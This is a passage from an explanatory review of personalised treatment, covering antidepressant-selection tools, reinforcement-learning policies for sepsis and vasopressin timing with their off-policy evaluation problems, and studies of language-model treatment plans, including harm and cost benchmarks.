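Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020) reply in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* that equal variances do not rule out substantial heterogeneity. The last term of the formula is negative if the drug most helps the patients who would do worst on placebo. In the example, a correlation of only −0.25 between the placebo score and the drug's effect would make the two variances equal.

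The comparison of variances is therefore good evidence against large variation in treatment effects that is unrelated to how patients would fare on placebo, but weak evidence against other kinds. It also provides little evidence about choosing between antidepressants, because two drugs could beat placebo by a similar amount on average and still suit different people. Anyone who claims to predict these differences still has to prove it, and so far the models have had little success.

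### Choosing a treatment for depression

Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues (2023), in *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy*, summarise four models for choosing between psychological therapies. Researchers tested each model by comparing patients who happened to receive the therapy it recommended with patients who did not. The advantage of receiving the recommended therapy was 0.40 and 0.47 standard deviations in two studies of post-traumatic stress disorder that tested the model on the same patients used to develop it. It was 0.09 in held-back patients with various diagnoses and 0.21 in depressed patients from outside the development trial, and neither result was statistically significant. In both stricter tests, the advantage was larger among patients with the strongest recommendations (0.33 and 0.38). Such models may be useful mainly for the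 minority of patients for whom one therapy looks clearly better.

Randomised trials of guided antidepressant choice have had mixed results. *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* reports on PReDicT, a trial in 913 patients. Its algorithm used patients' symptoms and computer tests of how they process emotional information. After eight weeks, 55.9% of patients had responded with the algorithm and 51.8% with usual care, a difference that chance could explain (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.56). In another large trial, doctors used genetic tests to guide their prescriptions. *A large trial of genotype-guided antidepressant prescribing finds no early benefit* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that symptoms were no better in the gene-guided group after three months, but more patients in that group were in remission by six months.

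PETRUSHKA, an online tool that doctor and patient use together, has had the clearest success. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, explain how it predicts symptoms after eight weeks:

outcome on drug X = predicted outcome on fluoxetine + predicted difference between X and fluoxetine

The first term comes from the records of 187,757 people in England who took fluoxetine, a common antidepressant. The second comes from 130 double-blind trials with about 40,000 participants, and it can vary with characteristics such as age and severity. For side effects and stopping treatment, the tool applies one odds ratio per drug to each patient's baseline risk, so it assumes the relative effect is the same for everyone. Patients also say which side effects would bother them most. The tool then ranks the drugs, giving equal weight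 to symptoms, stopping treatment and side effects.

The trial randomised 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK to PETRUSHKA or usual care, and its main analysis included 493. Within eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group and 27% of the usual-care group had stopped the prescribed drug (relative risk 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). Symptoms did not differ significantly at eight weeks. At 24 weeks the PETRUSHKA group scored about two points better on a 27-point depression scale, but only 129 patients in each group provided this score, fewer than half of those randomised. Everyone also knew which group they were in, and patients who help to choose a drug may be more willing to keep taking it.

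Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that the tool reduced the number of patients stopping treatment in primary care but made no significant difference among psychiatrists' patients. An accompanying editorial suggested that psychiatrists already choose well. But the published counts include only 33 patients outside primary care, far too few to show whether psychiatrists would benefit from the tool.

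The trial supports the idea that using PETRUSHKA helps people stay on their first antidepressant, but it does not show that the tool's predictions were responsible. The University of Oxford (2026), which led the trial, goes further, saying that PETRUSHKA shows antidepressant treatment can be personalised from the outset and calling the tool's potential impact "transformational". Doctors with the tool most often prescribed mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, while those without it most often chose sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. Patients in the PETRUSHKA group may have stayed on treatment longer because the drugs prescribed most often in that group are easier for most people to tolerate, or because someone asked what they wanted to avoid. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, told ConsultantLive that separating these explanations would take a much larger trial with a different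 design, such as a factorial trial, which could test the parts of the tool separately and together. His team is planning a double-blind study to test whether shared decision-making produces the benefit.

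## Recommending a sequence of treatments over time

Doctors usually wait weeks before reconsidering a patient's new antidepressant, but they must make new decisions every few hours when a patient in intensive care has sepsis. If blood pressure is too low, they can give intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, or vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood. Too much fluid can also damage organs, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Each dose changes the patient's condition and therefore what the next dose should be.

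There are too many possible treatment plans for a model to compare them all. With five dose levels for each of the two drugs, there are 25 options at each decision. Making a decision every four hours for 72 hours gives 25¹⁸ possible sequences, or more than 10²⁵. A treatment policy is much smaller, because it only has to specify a dose for each condition a patient might be in.

### How reinforcement learning derives a policy

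Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning policies from the consequences of decisions. A chess program can learn by trying moves and winning or losing games. Software cannot test doses on patients this way, so medical researchers mostly use offline reinforcement learning, which works from records of what doctors did.

The researchers first define a state s, which summarises the patient's condition, and an action a, such as a combination of doses. They also choose a reward r, for example +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. The value of an action is the total reward to expect if doctors take it now and choose well afterwards:

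Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′∣s, a) × V(s′)

Here P(s′∣s, a) is the probability that the patient moves to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available in that state. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose a patient has low blood pressure. Fluids would restore it in 80% of such patients and a vasopressor in 70%. Patients whose pressure is restored have an 80% chance of survival with fluids and 90% with the vasopressor, because the extra fluid later harms some patients. If pressure stays low, survival is 50% with either treatment. Overall survival is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% with fluids and 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% with the vasopressor. Ignoring the discount, the values are 48 and 56. A rule based only on the next blood pressure reading would choose fluids, even though fewer patients would survive.

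Policy iteration is one way to find the best policy. It starts with any policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches each state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until nothing changes. The resulting policy is optimal for the model built from the records, but it is optimal for patients only if the estimated probabilities capture the causal effects of the doses and the state contains everything in the patient's history that matters for the decision. The first condition requires the same assumptions as any other estimate of treatment effects from records.

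### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, introduced by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 intensive care admissions from one Boston teaching hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. An algorithm used 48 variables to assign each step to one of 750 states. The actions were 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses, and the reward depended on survival at 90 days.

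The researchers built 500 versions of the model from 80% of the admissions and used the other 20% to pick the one with the best worst-case estimate. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to +100, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

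*AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, by Wighton, announced the system for Imperial College London, where some of the researchers worked. The estimate behind that headline was a value of 84.5. If survival scores +100 and death −100, this corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, or less once the discount is included, compared with 16.4% in the test hospitals. A policy that at least halved deaths by adjusting two familiar treatments would be extraordinary in a field where, as the researchers wrote, attempts to find new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

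### Off-policy evaluation

No patient in the records was treated under the AI policy, so the researchers had to estimate its value by off-policy evaluation. The usual method is importance weighting, which extends the inverse-probability weighting described earlier to a series of decisions. Patients count for more if their doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Patient i's weight is

wᵢ = product over all steps of π(a∣s) / π_b(a∣s)

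where π(a∣s) is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action and π_b(a∣s) is the probability that doctors would. Weighted importance sampling, the version used for the AI Clinician, divides the weighted sum of the patients' rewards by the sum of the weights.

Suppose the policy recommends one dose at each of ten steps, and doctors choose that dose half the time. The chance of a match at all ten steps is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about ten of 10,000 patients will have received the recommended dose throughout. Each of them gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the rest get zero. If three of the ten die, the estimated mortality is 30%, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

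Researchers measure this loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is ten in this example. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, the effective sample size was only 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.2%, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses more of the data by evaluating a softened policy, which follows the recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise chooses as doctors would. Every patient then gets a weight above zero, but in the ten-step example the effective sample size rises only from 10 to about 26. Keeping the policy close to existing practice helps far more. If doctors agreed with it 90% of the time, about 3,500 of the 10,000 patients would match it throughout, but it would also have less room to improve on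 what doctors do.

### The case against the AI Clinician's evidence

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) warned about such evaluations months before the AI Clinician appeared in print, and three of the AI Clinician's developers helped to write it. The paper used a similar design and records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those 25 had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the policy. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

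With one common estimator, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat every other policy, because the only patients whose treatment matched it were those who needed neither. The same weakness was central to a 2019 dispute about the AI Clinician, in which Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a zero-drug policy often scored better than the doctors in that study.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the method evaluates a zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI policy could not benefit from the same bias because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both drugs. They added that in 513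 of the 750 states, more than 5% of past decisions matched the AI's choice.

The reply shows that the AI policy did not amount to withholding treatment, but it offers weaker support for the estimate of 84.5. Limiting rare actions at each step doesn't ensure that any patient received the whole recommended sequence. If doctors choose each recommended action 5% of the time, the chance that they match the policy ten times in a row is about one in ten trillion.

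The other main evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients did best when their doses were close to the ones it recommended. Gottesman and colleagues had already plotted mortality against the difference between given and recommended doses for their own learned policy. They found the expected U shape, with mortality rising on both sides of the recommended dose. But a policy that chose doses at random and one that gave no treatment also produced a U, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get much larger doses and die more often, while most of the recommended dose categories are close to zero by comparison. The distance from the recommendation therefore mostly reflects how much drug the patient got, whatever the policy. This makes the AI Clinician's dose comparison very weak evidence.

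The policies can also be unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues regrouped the same patients into 100 states from a different random starting point, the new policy matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices. Their learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favored an option that doctors had rarely tried.

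### Hazardous doses

Researchers can check a policy for obvious mistakes without estimating its value. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them in the Boston records.

| Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it when the situation arose |
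|---|---|
| Giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is very low | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Giving the maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is high | 2,986 of 118,869 (3%) |
| Giving no fluid when blood pressure and pressure in the central veins are both low | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Giving the maximum fluid dose when blood pressure is normal and there are signs of fluid overload | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

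The AI Clinician made three of these decisions less often than doctors did, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Across 984,269 data points, doctors made 21,489 such decisions. The original model recommended 20,079, and the retrained model recommended 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors made.

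That is a modest improvement, and a system meant for patients would probably need firm limits as well as a penalty. Some of the doctors' decisions may also have been reasonable, since they more often left low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and patients with a brain injury may need higher pressure than usual.

The same study gives another reason to distrust the value estimates. It estimated a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the scale was the same as in the 2018 paper, almost nobody would have died under the original policy and half of patients would have died under their doctors' care. In the 2018 paper, 18.9% of the Boston patients died within 90 days.

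### From records to the bedside

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. Festor and colleagues still described the 2018 version as a proof of concept. Researchers have since shown its advice to doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, but the study used 24 patient scenarios, and nobody was treated based on the answers. Such experiments can show whether advice changes a prescription, but not whether the changed prescription is better.

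*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scores critical care physicians' choices against experts' ratings of the options. This avoids the problem of tiny effective samples, but experts disagree about sepsis, and their agreement with a dose is not evidence that it improves survival.

Few systems of this kind have been tested in people. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published since 2016. Three tested their models prospectively in people, including one for insulin dosing, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records. The AI Clinician's effect on patients is still unknown eight years after its publication.

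### The timing error

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, 43 of which converted their records to regular time intervals. This can introduce look-ahead bias, which arises when researchers take a patient's measurements and doses from the same block of time.

Researchers might average a patient's blood pressure readings from 8:00 to 12:00 to get the state and add up the doses given in those four hours to get the action. The algorithm then treats the doses as a response to the readings, although some of the readings came after the doses. If the patient's pressure was 50 at 8:00, a vasopressor was started at 8:30, and later readings were around 75, the record makes it look as if a doctor gave a vasopressor to someone whose pressure was nearly normal.

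This order is impossible at the bedside. At 12:00, the software has data from 8:00 to 12:00 and must recommend a dose for the hours after 12:00. A policy trained on misaligned records has learned from information that will not be available when it makes a recommendation.

The error can also hide the effect of a treatment. In an invented example, 100 of 200 patients with low blood pressure are chosen at random to get a vasopressor. Blood pressure returns to normal in 80 of the treated patients and 30 of the untreated ones. Survival depends only on whether blood pressure recovers.

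| Pressure after the decision | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 72 (90%) | 30 | 27 (90%) |
| Still low | 20 | 10 (50%) | 70 | 35 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 82 (82%) | 100 | 62 (62%) |

The vasopressor raises survival by 20 percentage points. But if the state is the pressure measured after the dose, the algorithm compares patients within the first two rows, where treatment makes no difference. This adjusts for a consequence of the treatment, which was also the mistake in the model of COVID-19 deaths. If the state is the earlier pressure, all 200 patients start in the same state and the algorithm finds the full benefit. In real records the error could also make a useless drug look helpful, so its direction is hard to predict in a given study.

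Sun and Tang use the corrected order. They build the state from everything recorded up to the end of one block and take the action from the next. In the example above, the readings from 8:00 to 12:00 go with the doses from 12:00 to 16:00.

This removes the look-ahead but can create a different distortion. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 13:00 and the doctor raises the vasopressor dose at 13:10. The corrected record pairs the higher dose with the morning's normal readings and places the fall that prompted it after the dose change. An algorithm could learn from this that vasopressors lower blood pressure. Frost and colleagues looked for such reversals in intensive care patients on insulin. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell within the same block, their apparent order was reversed in over 70% of cases.

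They then tested the consequences in a simulator with 30 virtual diabetes patients, where the true result of each policy can be observed. Models trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than models trained on the original timings. Off-policy evaluation on the same blocks did not detect the loss and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved. The simulated clinician acted at random intervals, unlike real doctors, and diabetes is simpler than sepsis, so the size of the loss may not carry over.

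Shorter blocks reduce both distortions. Sun and Tang compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours in sepsis records. The policies with one- and two-hour blocks did best overall in one of their two training setups. But shorter blocks mean more steps, which makes importance weights more extreme. The comparison relied on those weights. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real times of decisions and using methods that allow for irregular intervals.

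### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

In septic shock, sepsis leaves blood pressure so low that patients need vasopressors. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin. A more recent and narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025).

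The researchers developed their rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and held back 628 others for internal validation. They then applied it to 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. The only decision each hour, for up to 120 hours, was whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with shorter-term measures such as blood pressure, organ function and the norepinephrine dose.

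| In the 10,217 external patients | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

When the doctors' action in a given hour matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Estimates from weighted importance sampling also favoured the rule, but the interval for the 628 internal patients was too wide to show whether the rule was better.

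In OVISS, patients were not randomly assigned to be treated according to the rule. Their doctors had never seen it and sometimes made the same choices for their own reasons. Suppose the rule recommends vasopressin for a dying patient whose family has asked doctors not to add treatment. The doctors don't start it, the patient dies, and the rule looks better because the death is counted among patients whose treatment departed from it. Alert doctors may also start vasopressin early and provide better care in other ways. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention this possibility, and they had no data on the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control.

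They adjusted for recorded differences and calculated an E-value, which is how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain the result. It was 1.46, meaning that the confounder would need to be associated with both matching the rule and death by a risk ratio of at least that size. By the same formula, a risk ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. Unrecorded reasons for withholding a drug in intensive care could easily be that strong.

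Two further checks are less reassuring than they look. The first tested whether matching the rule was associated with death falling in an odd or even hour, which it should not affect. The association was not significant, but the odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44), almost as far from 1 as the main result. The second tested a rule that should make no difference, starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock, and found an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). For most patients, that rule is not very different from what OVISS recommends, so the lack of benefit could equally be evidence against early vasopressin.

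The result also depended on choices in the analysis. With a discount factor of 0.95 per hour instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer significant. This is understandable, because a reward two days away then counts for 9% of its full weight instead of 62%, which changes the policy's aim. More worryingly, the association also lost significance when the researchers used two-hour blocks or weighted the parts of the reward equally. In the 2,362 cases where the rule advised vasopressin and doctors started it, they did so in the recommended hour only 338 times (14%).

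### What randomised trials of vasopressin found

Randomised trials give less reason to expect a large benefit. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes VASST, which assigned 778 patients with septic shock to norepinephrine alone or with low-dose vasopressin. Overall, survival was no better with vasopressin. Among patients with less severe shock, 35.8% of the vasopressin group and 46.1% of the norepinephrine-only group had died by 90 days. This fits the idea of starting vasopressin earlier, but Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a P value of 0.10 for whether the effect differed with severity, so chance could explain the pattern.

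In VANISH, another trial, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min, even lower than the OVISS rule's. VANISH showed no reduction in mortality, but according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, fewer patients on vasopressin needed a machine to replace their kidney function. OVISS found a similar association. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as an example, cites pooled trials of vasopressin and related drugs with a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) and says the OVISS result is better than one would expect. These trials do not refute the rule because they mostly tested whether to give vasopressin, not when.

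Another analysis of records seems to support early treatment. *Timing of Vasopressin Initiation and In-Hospital Mortality in Norepinephrine-Defined Shock* compared patients who started vasopressin within six hours of the onset of shock with those who started between six and 24 hours, and found lower mortality in the early group (odds ratio 0.69). It used two of the databases that OVISS had used, so it is not independent confirmation. It also left out patients who never needed vasopressin, which makes waiting look more dangerous than it is. A patient who recovered on norepinephrine alone while doctors waited was excluded, but one who got worse and needed vasopressin at hour ten counted as a case of delayed treatment.

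The VASSPR trial tests when to start vasopressin. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial, hospitals alternate between adding it once the other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and waiting until they reach 0.4. Doctors can depart from the assigned strategy if they think a patient needs something else. If the lower threshold saves lives, the case for starting early will be much stronger, but VASSPR does not test whether following the OVISS rule leads to better timing than using a single fixed threshold.

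## Treatment plans written by language models

The AI Clinician and the OVISS rule were each trained on data from one kind of patient to make one kind of decision. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can take a doctor's notes on almost any patient and write a diagnosis and a treatment plan in one answer. Developers train these models to predict text, including a lot of medical text, and some systems also look up guidelines before answering.

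A language model writes the kind of treatment plan that guidelines, papers and doctors recommend for similar patients. It usually does not estimate the patient's risk under each treatment, P(Yᵃ∣X), or the treatment effect, τ(X), so it skips most of the steps described so far. If the plan relies on an estimate of benefit, that estimate is usually an average from past trials.

### When following a guideline is enough

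An average is often enough to make the decision. In the earlier example of a patient with a recent blood clot, a model only needs to apply the guideline and check for active bleeding. Newer models are also better at following clear guidelines. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found that models' agreement with the US Preventive Services Task Force's recommendations on preventive care had improved markedly, and that the remaining deviations came mainly from noncommittal answers.

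Some months later, whether the patient should take an anticoagulant depends on their own risks. A language model can write that the drug's benefits probably outweigh its harms without having calculated either. It could use a validated risk calculator, but *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models have had trouble selecting the right one.

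Treatment is harder to plan for patients with several diseases, because most guidelines cover one disease at a time. If a patient has both a recent clot and a bleeding ulcer, the clot guideline favours an anticoagulant and the ulcer guideline favours stopping it. A model can quote both accurately without determining which danger is greater. In other cases, experts disagree. Flory, Ancker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model GPT-4 Compared to Endocrinologist Responses*, studied one such decision, whether to start a patient with diabetes on metformin or an alternative. Researchers can compare how often GPT-4 and specialists pick each drug, but they can't mark either choice as wrong.

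Prescribing also requires exact details about drugs. Palepu and colleagues wrote 600 multiple-choice questions from US and UK drug references. On the harder ones, Google's medical system AMIE got 57.9% right when it could look up the references, and primary care physicians who had the drug's label got 47.8%. The researchers had kept only questions that Google's Gemini model needed the label to answer, so the scores don't measure accuracy in everyday prescribing, but they are still a reason to have a pharmacist or ordering software check the doses.

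### Scoring a diagnosis and scoring a plan

Researchers can test a model's diagnostic ability by giving it cases whose final diagnosis is known and counting how often it reaches that diagnosis. The result depends on when in the case they ask. A study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 cases, revealing the information in stages. According to Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), the models were much better at reaching the final diagnosis than at the open-ended reasoning that comes before it.

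Management, which covers tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up, usually has no single right answer. Good doctors can treat the same patient differently because of the patient's preferences or what the local hospital offers. A plan also has several parts, so it can be mostly right and still omit an urgent test. Researchers therefore ask experts to rate whole plans, or to judge each possible action and then count the mistakes.

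Both methods can reward length. A plan that lists 20 actions, including all four that are necessary, gets full marks for completeness, and the other 16 do not lower its score unless the scoring also penalises unnecessary care. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Gemini-2 beat local general practitioners by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. The raters seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers. The practitioners' brief answers scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including what was important.

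A few decisions can be scored by expected benefit instead of expert opinion. Avnat, Yanko and Yoran (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked seven models which preventive services two patients should get first, and scored the choices by the years of life those services are expected to add. Several models outscored physicians who had answered the same survey earlier. But the models gave lifestyle changes, which can be highly effective, even lower priority than the physicians did. This scoring works only where earlier research has measured the benefit of each option.

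### AMIE and primary care physicians

AMIE has two parts. One chats with the patient. The other searches a library of 627 UK guideline documents and reads about six of them, then drafts four plans and merges them into one plan with citations. The version that Palepu and colleagues tested used Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Researchers compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Trained actors played every patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing who had written them.

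| Specialists' judgement | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall, first visit | 88% | 74% |
| Treatments appropriate, second visit | 85% | 71% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines, first visit | 89% | 75% |
| Treatments specified precisely enough, first visit | 94% | 67% |
| No inappropriate investigations, second visit | 79% | 83% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. But the design favoured a system that follows guidelines closely. The case writers had based each case on documents in the library that AMIE searched, and the physicians worked in North America and India, so they were less familiar with UK guidelines. Real patients also have long records and problems unrelated to the main complaint.

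*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 patients who had urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. AMIE also wrote management plans, which the researchers withheld from patients and doctors. Evaluators later compared these with the doctors' plans without knowing the source of each.

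The evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the doctors' in appropriateness (P = 0.1) or safety (P = 1.0), but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical (P = 0.003) and more cost-effective (P = 0.004). The comparison was uneven because the doctors saw the patient and could read the AMIE conversation first, whereas AMIE had only the chat. With 100 patients, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in appropriateness. Still, the doctors did better on practicality and cost-effectiveness, which cases built from guidelines hardly test.

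### Doctors with and without GPT-4

Models can also help doctors write their own plans. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomised 67 attending physicians and 25 residents to use conventional resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, alone or with GPT-4. Each doctor worked through five complex cases based on real patients, and the researchers scored the answers against criteria that experts had agreed on.

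Doctors using GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent more time on the cases, according to *Better Together*, which Mitchell (2025) wrote for the hospital where some of the researchers work. Some of the gain may therefore have come from thinking longer. GPT-4 alone and doctors using it differed by only 0.9 points, but the confidence interval extends about eight points either way, so the doctors may have improved GPT-4's answers or made them worse.

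The trial tested GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how much a current model would help. It also used five written cases, which cannot show whether patients would do better.

### Counting harmful advice

An average rating can hide a rare but dangerous mistake. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that counts such mistakes. It uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, ten in each of ten specialties. The benchmark lists plausible actions for every case, 4,249 in total, and three physicians rated how much good or harm each would do. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action, and an error of omission if it leaves out an appropriate action whose absence could harm the patient.

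Among 31 models, the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from about 9% for the best model to 22% for the worst. Omissions, typically of a test or follow-up visit, made up 77% of severe errors. Reassuring every patient and doing nothing else would have caused potentially severe harm in 29% of cases.

Wu and colleagues conclude that doing nothing was more harmful than any of the models. Doing nothing did result in severe errors in a larger share of cases. But two of the weakest models, o4 mini and GPT-4o mini, made about 40 severe errors in total, concentrated in fewer patients, compared with 29 for doing nothing.

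The benchmark's safety score gives each error a weight by severity, adds up the weights for a case and caps the sum at the weight of one severe error:

safety = 1 − min(w_severe, total weight of errors) / w_severe

If a severe error had a weight of 8 and a moderate error a weight of 2, a plan with two moderate errors would score 50%, and a plan with any severe error would score zero. In a subset of 30 cases, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on this measure than ten internal medicine physicians. The average model also gave complete plans more often than the physicians did.

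This lead may somewhat overstate the models' advantage. Picking the best of 31 models after seeing the scores inflates the lead. The physicians were generalists answering questions meant for specialists, although that is a realistic comparison for a primary care doctor with no specialist to ask. Eight language models, several of which the researchers later tested, had suggested the list of actions, so the list may fit models' plans better than doctors' plans.

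The researchers also measured restraint, the share of recommended actions that experts considered appropriate rather than of uncertain value. Safety was highest at intermediate restraint. Models that recommended very little missed necessary care, and those that recommended too much were also less safe. GPT-5, a restrained model, became safer when the researchers prompted it to recommend more, but the same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, less safe.

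Newer models are not automatically safer. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the paper, had a middling safety score. The benchmark remains open to new models. It avoids the most contested decisions. Wu and colleagues dropped any case that one of the specialists rejected, and counted an error as severe only if all the raters agreed. They also told raters to ignore cost.

### Liver cancer and the trouble with agreement

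Comparing a model's advice with how doctors treated real patients may be a way to test it without relying on expert opinion. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models*, gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 the records of 13,614 Koreans with newly diagnosed liver cancer and asked for treatment recommendations based on US and European guidelines. Patients with early disease lived longer when their treatment matched the models' advice, but ecancer's *LLM treatment advice agrees with physician recommendations in early stage HCC* reports that patients with advanced disease died sooner when their treatment matched it.

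Confounding by indication could make the models' advice look good in early disease and bad in advanced disease. The models' recommendations depended more on the tumour, and the doctors' more on how well the liver was working. According to The ASCO Post, doctors avoided curative treatment in early disease when the liver was weak. This departed from the guidelines, and these patients would probably have died sooner anyway. In advanced disease, doctors departed from the guidelines for patients whose livers still worked well, treating the tumour directly instead of giving drugs that act on the whole body. These patients would probably have lived longer anyway.

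The same problem undermined the dose comparison for the AI Clinician. The study does show that the models and doctors weighed liver function differently, which is a good reason for caution in complicated cases.

### What the plans would cost

In October 2026, *NEJM AI* published the first systematic measurement of what care recommended by language models would cost. The researchers gave the models 200 anonymous notes from US outpatient and emergency visits, without the doctor's plan, and asked for a plan for each. They then compared each plan with what the doctor had documented, and priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates. The study tested 24 systems, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) explains that the main result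 is an average over the 20 general-purpose models.

| Average per visit | Models | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $176 | $71 |
| Referrals (the remainder) | $138 | $26 |
| Total | $314 | $97 |

The models' plans cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'. Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599, so even the lowest was more than twice the physicians' average. The models also recommended nearly twice as many new medications, whose cost is not included in these totals. Systems built specifically for medicine did not recommend less treatment than the other models.

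Doctors ordered no tests in 66.5% of visits, and much of the extra testing came from these visits. Depending on the model, the plans added tests in 45% to 79% of them. Most of the added tests were routine panels, such as blood counts, cholesterol or thyroid hormone. Instructing the models to be careful with money reduced the extra testing but did not eliminate it.

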